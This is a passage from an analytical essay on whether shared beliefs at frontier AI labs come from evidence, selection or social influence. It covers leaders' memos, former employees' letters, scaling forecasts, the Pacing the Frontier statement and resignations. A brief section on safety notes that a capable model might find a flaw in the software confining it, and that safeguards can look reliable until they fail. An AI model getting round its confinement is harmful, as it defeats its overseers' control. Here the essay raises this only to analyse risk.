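People can become more extreme in this way without any desire to conform. For example, there might be twenty equally strong arguments about whether a lab should build a more capable model, ten in favour and ten against. Each argument in favour doubles the odds that building it is right, and each argument against halves them, so someone who knew all twenty would be undecided. If four colleagues each know two arguments in favour and one against, with no overlap, each starts out 67% sure that building it is right (odds of two to one). After they share their arguments, each knows eight in favour and four against, and is 94% sure (odds of 16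 to one).

These staff mistakenly treat the arguments they have heard as a fair sample of those that exist. They could correct this by looking for the six missing arguments against, but people who have already talked to every colleague may feel they have heard every argument.

| Condition | Zurich students | Decentralized groups | Colorado groups | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial views | Varied | Varied | Alike | Partly alike |
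| Reasons exchanged | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Source of influence | Everyone equally | A few contacts each | About five others | Colleagues and leaders |
| Answer that anyone can check | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Duration | One session | One session | One session | Years |

Engineers who compare forecasts of next month's test results are much like the decentralized groups, while colleagues discussing whether the company should exist are closer to the Colorado groups. No experiment in the table lasted long enough to show the effect of working together for years. That might deepen a shared belief or give people time to find the missing arguments.

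### Talks and memos at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, communicates with the staff unusually often. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*, describes an hour-long talk that Amodei gives every two weeks from a three- or four-page document, on subjects ranging from product strategy to geopolitics. A large fraction of the company attends in person or online. Someone who went to every talk would spend about 26 hours a year hearing his views. Amodei also writes on Slack throughout the week, and has said that he spends a third of his time, perhaps 40%, making sure the company's culture is good.

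According to a Washington Post investigation quoted by Slashdot, Amodei's talks, essays and memos have established a set of beliefs that people inside Anthropic treat as "obvious, urgent and righteous". These include that AI will inevitably supersede humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that the company's model Claude might be conscious.

Working at Anthropic gives staff more evidence about some subjects than others. They see new models before the public does, so they may have good reasons to expect rapid progress. They can also observe Claude closely, but there is no agreed test for consciousness. Building AI models gives most employees no special knowledge of how China would respond to American restrictions. If staff agree as firmly about China as about technical progress, shared evidence from inside the lab is unlikely to explain their agreement about China.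 Selection could explain it, because many early employees came from a community that had discussed all three subjects before Anthropic existed.

赵, in *他预言AI将毁灭人类，却仍在全力建造它*, cites a person in frequent contact with the founders at the time, who said that fear of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also strongly united them. According to The Information's profile, Amodei seldom listens to people outside an inner circle. Frequent talks by such a leader would spread the circle's beliefs widely but bring in little from outside, the reverse of the arrangement that worked best in March's simulation.

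Amodei describes a more open company. He says he speaks candidly, answers employees' questions and avoids corporate language, and that staff believe "everyone else there is working for the right reason". Such trust could make it easier to admit a doubt, but it could also make people less inclined to check a colleague's reasoning, even though an honest person can still be wrong.

Amodei has also welcomed criticism from outside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his long reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. Amodei wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day, and he conceded that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes. But he defended the company's long-standing strategy, a "race to the top" in which a responsible lab at the frontier raises standards across the industry. A spokesperson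 gave Nolan much the same explanation. These replies show that the company's leaders are willing to admit particular errors, but not how often employees have changed their minds about the strategy itself.

Leaders' messages may have less effect at other labs. The OpenAI employee leogao, for example, guessed that most colleagues did not share their leaders' convictions about AGI.

### What former employees noticed

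*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes both open discussion and pressure to agree. Vendrov had doubts about the company's research within weeks of joining, but he thought his colleagues were brilliant and its leaders very responsive to criticism. He also knew that he tended to be too fond of his own theories, so he decided to be more open-minded: "I swallow my doubts".

By mid-December a friend outside the company could see that he was unhappy. He felt that the company was not doing what mattered, but he could not win any of the arguments about it, and concluded that he needed to work harder and find stronger evidence. His colleagues may have been right, or he may have lost because he was new and they had rehearsed the same arguments many times. Either way, someone counting opinions in the office might have put him down as agreeing when he was privately unconvinced.

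In another scene, someone at lunch said that everyone was at the company because they worried about existential risk. A teammate of Vendrov's replied that some people just found the technology exciting. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the conversation moved on. Even at a company of about forty people, staff had different motives and could say so, though perhaps not comfortably.

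Vendrov wrote this account more than three years later, mostly from memory. He cautions that he held a junior role for a short time, that emotional moments are easier to remember, and that the account does not describe Anthropic today.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, in November 2026 (Zarkesh, 2026). Zarkesh had come to doubt that Anthropic's existence made the world better, but "didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left". Zarkesh writes that biases are particularly hard to recognize when intelligent, well-intentioned colleagues share them.

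Zarkesh suggests a reason for such a bias. Anthropic justifies building frontier models largely by arguing that less trustworthy companies would otherwise lead. This justification weakens as its staff come to think better of those companies. The employee in the earlier example joined a lab because they thought its presence at the frontier cut the risk of catastrophe from 23% to 20%. If they learned that its rivals were more careful than they had thought, both figures might fall to 15%. The world would be safer than they had believed, but their reason for working at the lab would have disappeared. Someone who sees their work as helping humanity may find this good news hard to accept.

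Zarkesh also writes in the letter that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating progress, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. Staff who changed their views together might have been learning from the same events, or each might have been reassured by seeing the others change theirs.

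In the three months after leaving, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists. Zarkesh's views moved further from those of former colleagues during this time, as the table in the first section predicts for people whose colleagues have influenced them. But Zarkesh had serious doubts before leaving, as selection predicts, and the new acquaintances may also have influenced Zarkesh. New evidence may have mattered too. The letter praises OpenAI for publishing technical measurements that labs normally guard closely, and treats this as a sign of good faith.

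凤凰网's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) also reports from the letter that Zarkesh had already called the company's culture a "hive mind" while working there, without realizing that its distrust of other labs might be turning potential partners into enemies. Zarkesh urged former colleagues to talk to more people outside the company. According to the letter, few people leave Anthropic, so few have seen how their opinions change afterwards.

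There is less evidence about OpenAI. Critics who advise people not to work at labs cite Richard Ngo, a former research scientist at the company, as having noticed first-hand how institutional pressure can distort employees' thinking. But people who leave a lab and write about it are unlikely to be typical of its staff, and someone whose opinions didn't change there would have less to write about.

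### What would a before-and-after study need?

Joe Carlsmith set out his views in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* shortly before he started work there, and the essay is an unusually detailed baseline. Comparing it with a later statement would show whether his views had changed. The comparison would still cover only one person, who expected to be more worried than most of his colleagues and who showed the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it.

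A study of many recruits would also have to follow similar people who did not join, because news about AI changes everyone's opinions. Suppose that joiners' estimates of the risk rise from 8% to 11% over two years, while those of people who turned down offers rise from 11% to 20%, which roughly doubles the odds. If the joiners' odds would also have doubled had they not joined, their estimate would have reached about 15%, so working at the lab has made them less worried than they would have been. A researcher who followed only the joiners would see their estimate rise and conclude that the lab had made them more worried.

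Even this comparison could not show whether colleagues had persuaded the joiners or the joiners had learned something reassuring from internal evidence. Outside checks of that evidence would help, but they seem rare in the field. In a pilot study of ten AI alignment papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or external adversarial testing of its main claim. The sample is small, so the true share could be as high as 28%, and only one person assessed the papers.

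Researchers could ask recruits about several subjects, including some on which the lab has little private information. If recruits changed their minds only about the capabilities of unreleased models, they would probably have learned from internal evidence. If they moved just as far toward their colleagues' views on China or rival companies' motives, social influence would be the better explanation.

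## Is the shared belief in scaling a bias or a piece of knowledge?

Many researchers at frontier labs share the scaling hypothesis, the view that known methods will keep producing more general abilities as computing power, data and model size increase. The hypothesis implies predictions that come true or fail within months or years, whereas beliefs about catastrophe are hard to check. This offers a rare chance to find out whether a view common inside the labs was a shared error.

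### How a theory became a reason to join

The idea is older than the labs. According to Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay from 2020, a few pioneers of neural networks already believed something like it, but they lacked the computers to test it. Researchers then found that a language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as its developers use more computing power. Gwern uses the formula

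error = 2.57 / C^0.048,

where C is the computing power that goes into training, in units of a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Each tenfold increase in C reduces the error by about 10%. For GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, C was 3,640 and the formula gives an error of 1.73. With 1,000 times as much computing power, the error would fall to 1.24.

GPT-3 was 117 times as large as its predecessor, and it could learn new tasks from a few examples, though nobody had specifically designed it to. Gwern had expected the benefits of size to start running out by then. The formula does not show which abilities will appear as the error falls, and Gwern knew of nobody who could predict what a still larger model would learn.

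Most of the field remained unconvinced. Google Brain and DeepMind, then separate, had far more money than OpenAI, but Gwern thought they did not believe in scaling the way Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI did. DeepMind expected to have to discover the right algorithms one by one, roughly as if rebuilding a brain in parts. Sutskever said that besides data and computing power, the field had lacked "conviction" that the combination would work.

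OpenAI made what Gwern called a "startup-like bet" on scaling, and changed its corporate form to raise the money for it. A company in that position has little reason to hire researchers who think larger models are a dead end, and such researchers have little reason to join. Belief in scaling could thus become an unstated condition of working there. When Amodei and other OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, it became a second lab whose leaders already believed in scaling.

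Belief in scaling was never universal among AI lab staff. Leogao, an OpenAI employee, guessed in 2025 that most colleagues did not take AGI seriously. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP that "just scaling up" language models would not lead to human-level AI, according to Digital Journal. The belief probably mattered most among the early researchers and leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

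The early researchers committed to scaling before the strongest evidence for it arrived, so selection explains much of their agreement, but that does not show they were wrong.

### What 25 researchers said

The most detailed comparison of views inside and outside the labs is Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The participants included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but the paper does not report results separately for each lab.

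The interviews were about AI systems that could meaningfully contribute to developing frontier models, and so might help build better successors, which would build better ones still. Current lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement. Academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. Former lab staff were divided, and participants from nonprofits and the rest of industry mostly saw obstacles.

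Affiliation did not determine everyone's view. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, because a computer could search through the many design decisions that affect a model's performance. A PhD student thought such a search would find only the easy improvements, because nobody can tell in advance which idea will change the field. Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether judgment about ideas will also improve with scale.

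People at the labs gave several explanations for the gap. One current or former lab researcher (the study anonymized everyone) stressed having seen first-hand how fast models had improved. Staff remembered the objections from two and four years earlier, and those objections "just turned out to be false". All the current lab researchers also said that discussions at work about AI improving itself were regular and encouraged. One was impressed that leaders raised their worries openly and urged staff to think about them.

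Participants at labs also mentioned selection, saying that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the labs. More sceptical participants said that labs have a reason to exaggerate what their technology can do, because they answer to investors rather than peer reviewers.

These answers include all three causes of agreement discussed earlier. Experiencing rapid progress is common evidence, encouragement from leaders is influence, and believers leaving academia is selection. We cannot tell from the interviews how much each contributed. The four former employees had divided views, which could be because influence wears off or because people who had always doubted were the ones who left, but four people are too few to tell which.

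Field and colleagues found ten of their 25 participants through professional contacts and recommendations, and others through papers and workshops on related subjects. People willing to spend an hour discussing AI that improves itself may also take the idea more seriously than the 157 who did not take part. Field developed the categories of analysis alone, and no one else checked them. Anthropic's model Claude then sorted the interviews by whether the participant saw a clear path or obstacles. With only seven lab researchers in the sample, reading two interviews differently could noticeably change the result.

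Twenty of the 25 participants considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so believing in rapid progress had not made them complacent. Those who expressed little concern were largely academics. *Big Picture AI Safety*, an earlier set of interviews from 2023 and early 2024, found a similar combination of belief in rapid progress and concern about risk. Many of its respondents expected the first human-level AI to be a scaled-up language model with some modifications. Belief in scaling is therefore distinct from the manageability belief, and many people hold only the first.

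### Academics have a culture too

Like lab staff, the people who doubt them may share assumptions. One professor told Field and colleagues that in academia "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A PhD student said that anyone in academia who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher thought academics might also fear losing funding.

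This caution dates from earlier decades, when researchers promised too much and the disappointments led to periods of low funding and interest known as AI winters. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) says in its report on the future of AI research that the field learned to avoid speculating about the future and left the subject to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. That lesson was reasonable when AI kept falling short of predictions, but it could become a shared error once the technology began to exceed them.

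The movement of believers from universities to labs would also widen the gap from both sides. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 academics believe in scaling, and that labs hire 150 of the believers but only ten of the sceptics. Belief among the remaining academics falls from 30% to 18%, while among the recruits it is 94%, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. A journalist who then asked both groups would find a deep disagreement between industry and academia among people who had all been academics a year earlier.

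### The 2025 survey and what followed

AAAI also surveyed its community for the report, which appeared in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were mainly academics and 19% worked in corporate research. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. More than 60% thought human-level reasoning would require systems that are at least half symbolic, meaning that they manipulate explicit rules and facts as older AI programs did.

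Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. The result is still consistent with the interviews, and it shows that the labs' central belief was a minority view in that community.

Progress since then has supported the belief in scaling. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, and by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that existing methods were close to their limits in reasoning.

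Success in mathematics does not strictly refute the 76%, because they answered a question about AGI. According to The Decoder, the AAAI report also identified other weaknesses, including poor long-term planning and an inability to keep learning after training, and this success does not show that developers have overcome them all. The two sides can also disagree about what counts as scaling. Besides training larger models on more text, developers have rewarded them for correct answers, given them more time to work on each problem, and built software that lets them act as agents. A sceptic could say that size alone was not enough, as LeCun had argued. A believer could answer that developers were already using these methods in early 2025, so the methods were among the "current AI approaches" in AAAI's question.

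### Who predicted progress best?

Forecasts with numbers and dates provide a stricter test. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Someone who expected what leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

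| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
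| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like those on the Millennium list | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about both tests in the table, so the typical outsider's forecast was even further off. Todd had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. The forecast of 2054 came from experts, since more than 1,000 people who had published at leading conferences answered that survey in December 2024.

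Outsiders have sometimes forecast AI progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was also close on several other tests, but it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. People who follow benchmarks closely can apparently forecast results accurately without working at a lab. According to Todd, most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

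A stricter way of grading makes company leaders look much worse. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) had settled five prominent predictions by August 2026 and marked four as misses. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Under this method, a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss. Todd's conclusion is about how far off people were, so a six-month forecast for something that takes 18 months does much better than a 30-year forecast for something that takes two years. Both assessments can be right, since the leaders were usually too early and most other people were too late by a larger margin.

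Leaders' commercial incentives therefore seem to have biased their forecasts in the expected direction without making those forecasts the least accurate. Someone with a reason to exaggerate can still forecast better than a disinterested person who lacks information. Leaders also have some control over what they predict, because a chief executive who expects AI to write most of a company's code can tell the staff to use it.

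These comparisons are only indirect evidence about employees, because Todd scored leaders' public statements rather than employees' private forecasts. But the lab researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed held the same general view, and events have so far supported it better than the sceptical one. The common belief at the labs that AI would keep improving quickly looks much more like knowledge than a shared error.

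This knowledge may not be very deep, however. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields made forecasts about threats to humanity. After 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that individual forecasters did not beat a simple program that extended existing trends. Many of the questions were about subjects other than AI, such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Still, an employee who expected AI trends to continue could have made better forecasts about AI than most experts in recent years without understanding what caused those trends.

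### Why being right about progress is not enough

If lab researchers are right about fast progress, that alone is a reason to worry more about AI. Suppose a sceptic sees a 20% chance that AI will become dangerously capable within ten years, a lab researcher sees an 80% chance, and both think that if it does, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. Their overall estimates are then 2% and 8%. If events persuade the sceptic that the researcher was right about progress, the sceptic's estimate should rise to 8%. The belief that the risk is manageable concerns the 10%, which the evidence about progress has not reduced.

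Evidence about that number differs in several ways from evidence about progress.

| | Will models become more capable? | Can developers keep the danger acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Benchmarks, training results and sales | Tests of safeguards on existing models, and arguments about future ones |
| Time until the answer is known | Months or a few years | Possibly many years |
| Who can check | Anyone who can use the models | Often only the developer |
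| What a mistake looks like | A forecast that misses | Possibly nothing unusual until a safeguard fails |

A researcher who trusts a safeguard too much may see it work for years, because no model has yet been able to defeat it. If scaling continues, the models that most need safeguards will also be the least like the models used to test them. So if the scaling hypothesis is true, some of the evidence that its believers might cite for safety is weaker.

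Scaling laws predict a model's average error well, but safety depends on particular abilities, such as whether the model can find a flaw in the software that confines it. A lab could forecast its next model's overall performance almost perfectly and still fail to anticipate an ability that matters for safety.

Whether the risk is manageable also involves a conditional question: how much would a given set of precautions reduce it? We can observe what happens with the precautions that developers take, but not what would have happened with others. In November 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) noted that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. We don't yet know how quickly that success declines on conditional and other unusual questions.

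### How success can produce unearned confidence

Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that a lab's staff have good judgment about AI. Staff with good judgment would have had an 80% chance of being right about scaling, and staff without it a 40% chance. Learning that the staff were right about scaling doubles the odds that their judgment is good, to two to one. If the same percentages applied to manageability, the chance that the staff were right about it would rise from 60% to 67%. If skill at one question had nothing to do with skill at the other, that chance would stay at 60%.

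Now suppose the staff correctly predict that AI will pass ten difficult tests. An outsider who counted these as ten separate successes would double the odds ten times, become almost certain that the staff have good judgment, and put their chance of being right about manageability at 80%. But all ten predictions may follow from the single belief that scaling works. In that case they count as one success, and the outsider should stay at 67%. Counting them separately would be the mistake of treating correlated opinions as independent, made with one group's predictions instead of many people's answers.

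The staff could make the same mistake about themselves, because people who have repeatedly heard that their approach would fail, and then seen it succeed, may learn to discount objections in general. That habit helps when the next critic says that models have stopped improving, but it misleads them when a critic says that a safeguard will not work on a more capable model, because earlier critics' wrong predictions about scaling have no bearing on that claim.

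Gwern makes a version of this leap in the 2020 essay, calling AI researchers' comments on risk "meaningless" because they had no coherent account of how progress happens. The argument works against anyone who said that AI was safe because it would never become powerful, but not against critics who expected rapid progress and concluded that nobody could control the result. Some of the labs' harshest critics agree with them about scaling, so the success of that prediction supports both sides equally.

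### Does understanding capabilities help people judge risk?

Defenders of the labs can reply that nobody can judge a danger without understanding the technology that causes it. Someone who expected AI to remain a clumsy assistant would not have planned how to contain an AI skilled at hacking. Staff who foresaw this ability had more time to prepare, and they may also know which of outsiders' fears are unrealistic.

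Sceptics have been wrong about methods of controlling AI as well as about its progress. According to an AAAI report, most AI researchers would have laughed five years earlier at the idea of guiding a leading AI system with plain English instructions, such as to choose the response that sounds most like what a wise and peaceful person would say. Developers now use such methods. If lab staff were right that this could work, that should count for more than a correct forecast of a benchmark, because it concerns safety itself. But the same report describes today's approaches to aligning AI as "extremely brittle" and expresses doubt that any of them is the right way to proceed.

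The 2022 tournament offers some support for the defenders' reply. On four questions about AI progress, domain experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, while superforecasters gave only 9.7%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the domain experts were also more pessimistic than the superforecasters about the long-run threat from AI. The group that better predicted AI progress was therefore also more worried. Superforecasters who thought the danger was small because they expected slow progress now have a reason to reconsider.

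Among individuals, the connection disappears. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The most accurate group was neither clearly more nor less worried than the least accurate, and the correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. This is limited evidence about AI in particular, because the accuracy scores also covered subjects such as the price of hydrogen. The overall score would not show that someone was good at predicting AI but poor at predicting energy costs.

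Karger and colleagues report that specialists and superforecasters discussed their reasons for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side substantially changed the other's views. They disagreed about events that might happen decades later, so neither group could point to a result that showed the other was wrong.

How far an outsider should defer to lab staff therefore depends on the claim. Their forecasting record justifies considerable trust when they say a new ability will arrive soon, and perhaps some when they say which dangers it will create. It provides much less support for a claim that a safeguard will hold, which is better judged by how well labs have predicted the risks of their own models. Correct forecasts of AI progress are hardly evidence for staff's claim that the world is better off with their company at the frontier, since many people who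 made the same forecasts believe the opposite.

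## Do lab employees disagree, and what happens to those who do?

Lab employees disagree in public about how fast AI should advance, which laws their companies should support and whether those companies behave responsibly. Some stay and argue, and occasionally win, while others leave. But few current employees seem to have argued publicly that their own lab should stop building frontier models while its rivals continue. Staff could therefore disagree openly about many things and still share a mistaken view on whether their lab should stop.

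### Who signed *Pacing the Frontier*?

*Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared on 28 July 2026, asked for tools that could slow automated AI research, not for an immediate slowdown. A copy of the signatory list from that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. About 47% worked at Anthropic, 29% at OpenAI, 17% at Google and 5% at Meta.

The AI researcher Andrew Trask divided that evening's count by the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. The blogger thezvi reproduces the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and notes that xAI was conspicuously missing.

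| Company | Share who signed | Employees | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because Trask seems to have divided the number of signatories from all of Google by the number of staff at DeepMind alone. One signatory, for example, is a security officer at Google Cloud.

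Even at Anthropic, nine in ten employees had not signed by that evening. Many may not have heard of the statement, since Trask counted on its first day. The number of signers later reached 1,386, which would be only about 5% of the staff at the three companies in the table even if every signer had worked there.

Senior people were more likely to sign. Those who did include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and four of his co-founders, and people who lead safety work at OpenAI, Google and Meta. An Anthropic recruiter and a salesperson also signed, so the concern extends beyond researchers.

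Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, so their employees who signed it were agreeing with their employers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. Still, nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, so some of them apparently expected repercussions, whether from managers, colleagues or the public.

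The higher share at Anthropic could mean that its staff worry more, that they followed their chief executive, or that the organizers knew more people there.

The signatories also agree less than their shared statement suggests. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that "emerging risks" in the statement could mean either today's security failures or machines replacing humanity. thezvi thought the ambiguity was deliberate and wise, because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger.

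Three signatories from OpenAI held very different views, which a count of signatures alone would not show. Micah Carroll wrote that the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping and looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures". Dean Ball, who leads the company's work on strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to plan for one.

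Open letters can also reveal disagreement that staff had kept to themselves. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Employees who privately doubt that AI should advance so quickly may assume they are alone and say nothing until they see hundreds of colleagues' names. Earlier in 2026, a letter from hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees opposing some military uses of AI served the same purpose. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signatories wrote that officials could play the companies off against one another only "if none of us know where the others stand".

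### Where does the disagreement stop?

*Pacing the Frontier* starts from the premise that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Signatories from rival labs accepted that premise, whatever else they disagreed about. It may well be true, but it also gives each signatory's employer an excuse not to act first, so people at every lab have the same motive to believe it.

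Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution, told Reuters in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post that AI companies exaggerate how far this is "a pure coordination problem". He said anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". Irving has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, so his disagreement is unlikely to come from ignorance of how the labs work.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, six weeks after signing the statement. His colleagues Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith had also signed it, but they stayed.

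Coxon was a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), his seven posts about leaving had 169 million views within days, 28 times as many as a well-known resignation from OpenAI in 2024. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He objected to what the race might make it do later, because he said a company under pressure has to "cut corners". He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

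If he is right, staff overestimate how dangerous the world would be without their company at the frontier. Shaya Zarkesh, who had recently left Anthropic, later made a similar criticism. Two former employees are a small sample, but both questioned how much safer the company makes the world by being at the frontier, which current staff seldom do in public.

Several current employees supported Coxon's account of the danger. Hubinger added that he thought Anthropic was "trying its best". According to Nolan, Samuel Marks wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan under which Anthropic would continue to build AI.

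paddo concludes that the disagreement was never about the facts. That seems right about the danger. But whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes a catastrophe less likely is also a matter of fact, even though nobody can observe the answer, and it is probably where Coxon and his former colleagues differ most.

Support also came from other labs, though not always in direct reply to Coxon. Later in September, Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released videos of current and former lab employees. In one, Neel Nanda, a current Google DeepMind employee, gave a high estimate of the risk of extinction. In another, Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who was still working on alignment at OpenAI, said that the labs were racing each other "kind of blindfolded".

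### Should a dissenter leave or speak up?

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who think their organization is going wrong have two main options. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty keeps people from leaving at once, so their efforts to change the organization have more time to work.

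The people who care most about a problem are often the first to leave, so the organization loses its most persistent critics. But leaders also have more reason to listen to someone who could leave than to someone who has nowhere else to go.

A lab can lose most of its dissenters without high turnover. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 employees think it should not be building frontier models. Each year 30% of them leave, compared with 5% of everyone else. In the first year 75 people leave, so the lab keeps more than 92% of its staff. If it hires nobody, after three years 34 of the 100 dissenters are left, and their share of the staff has fallen from 10% to about 4%. This is the attrition step of the attraction-selection-attrition model, applied to a belief instead of a personality trait.

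The best-known case of disagreement is OpenAI in 2024. That March, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report on the worries of staff at leading AI companies. Two months later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left to start the company Safe Superintelligence. Jan Leike, who led the team working on how to control superintelligent AI, resigned the same week, complained that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Machine Brief), and joined Anthropic. Schulman followed him there in August.

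Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who also left OpenAI in 2024, found before leaving that the company was becoming more divided into separate groups and that influencing the direction of the technology was harder. In Hirschman's terms, exit became more attractive to her as voice grew weaker. The OpenAI employee leogao described a similar pattern among worried colleagues.

OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticizing the company, and those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it would drop them.

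Soon afterwards, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter about such restrictions. According to The Hill, six signed anonymously, and the group asked AI companies not to make agreements that forbid criticism over risk. They argued that without effective government oversight, staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

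When a worried employee moves from one lab to another, both labs may become more uniform, even though the amount of dissent in the industry stays the same. For example, someone who distrusts OpenAI's approach to safety may leave for Anthropic because they trust it more, so a larger share of the staff at each lab then agrees with its approach. Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's seven founders had themselves left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough.

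People who leave a lab can also return. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined its board and safety committee in September 2026. Axios reports that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment.

Someone who resigns publicly can use the resignation to voice disagreement. Coxon called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), and in November he spoke to protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters. He probably reached more people this way than he could have inside the company, but he no longer takes part in decisions about how to train its next model.

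### What can researchers win from inside?

Some staff have had considerable influence without leaving. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of senior researchers who have challenged executives at OpenAI and other labs. Their skills are so scarce that companies have offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. These researchers have a strong voice because they could easily go elsewhere, a mechanism Hirschman described.

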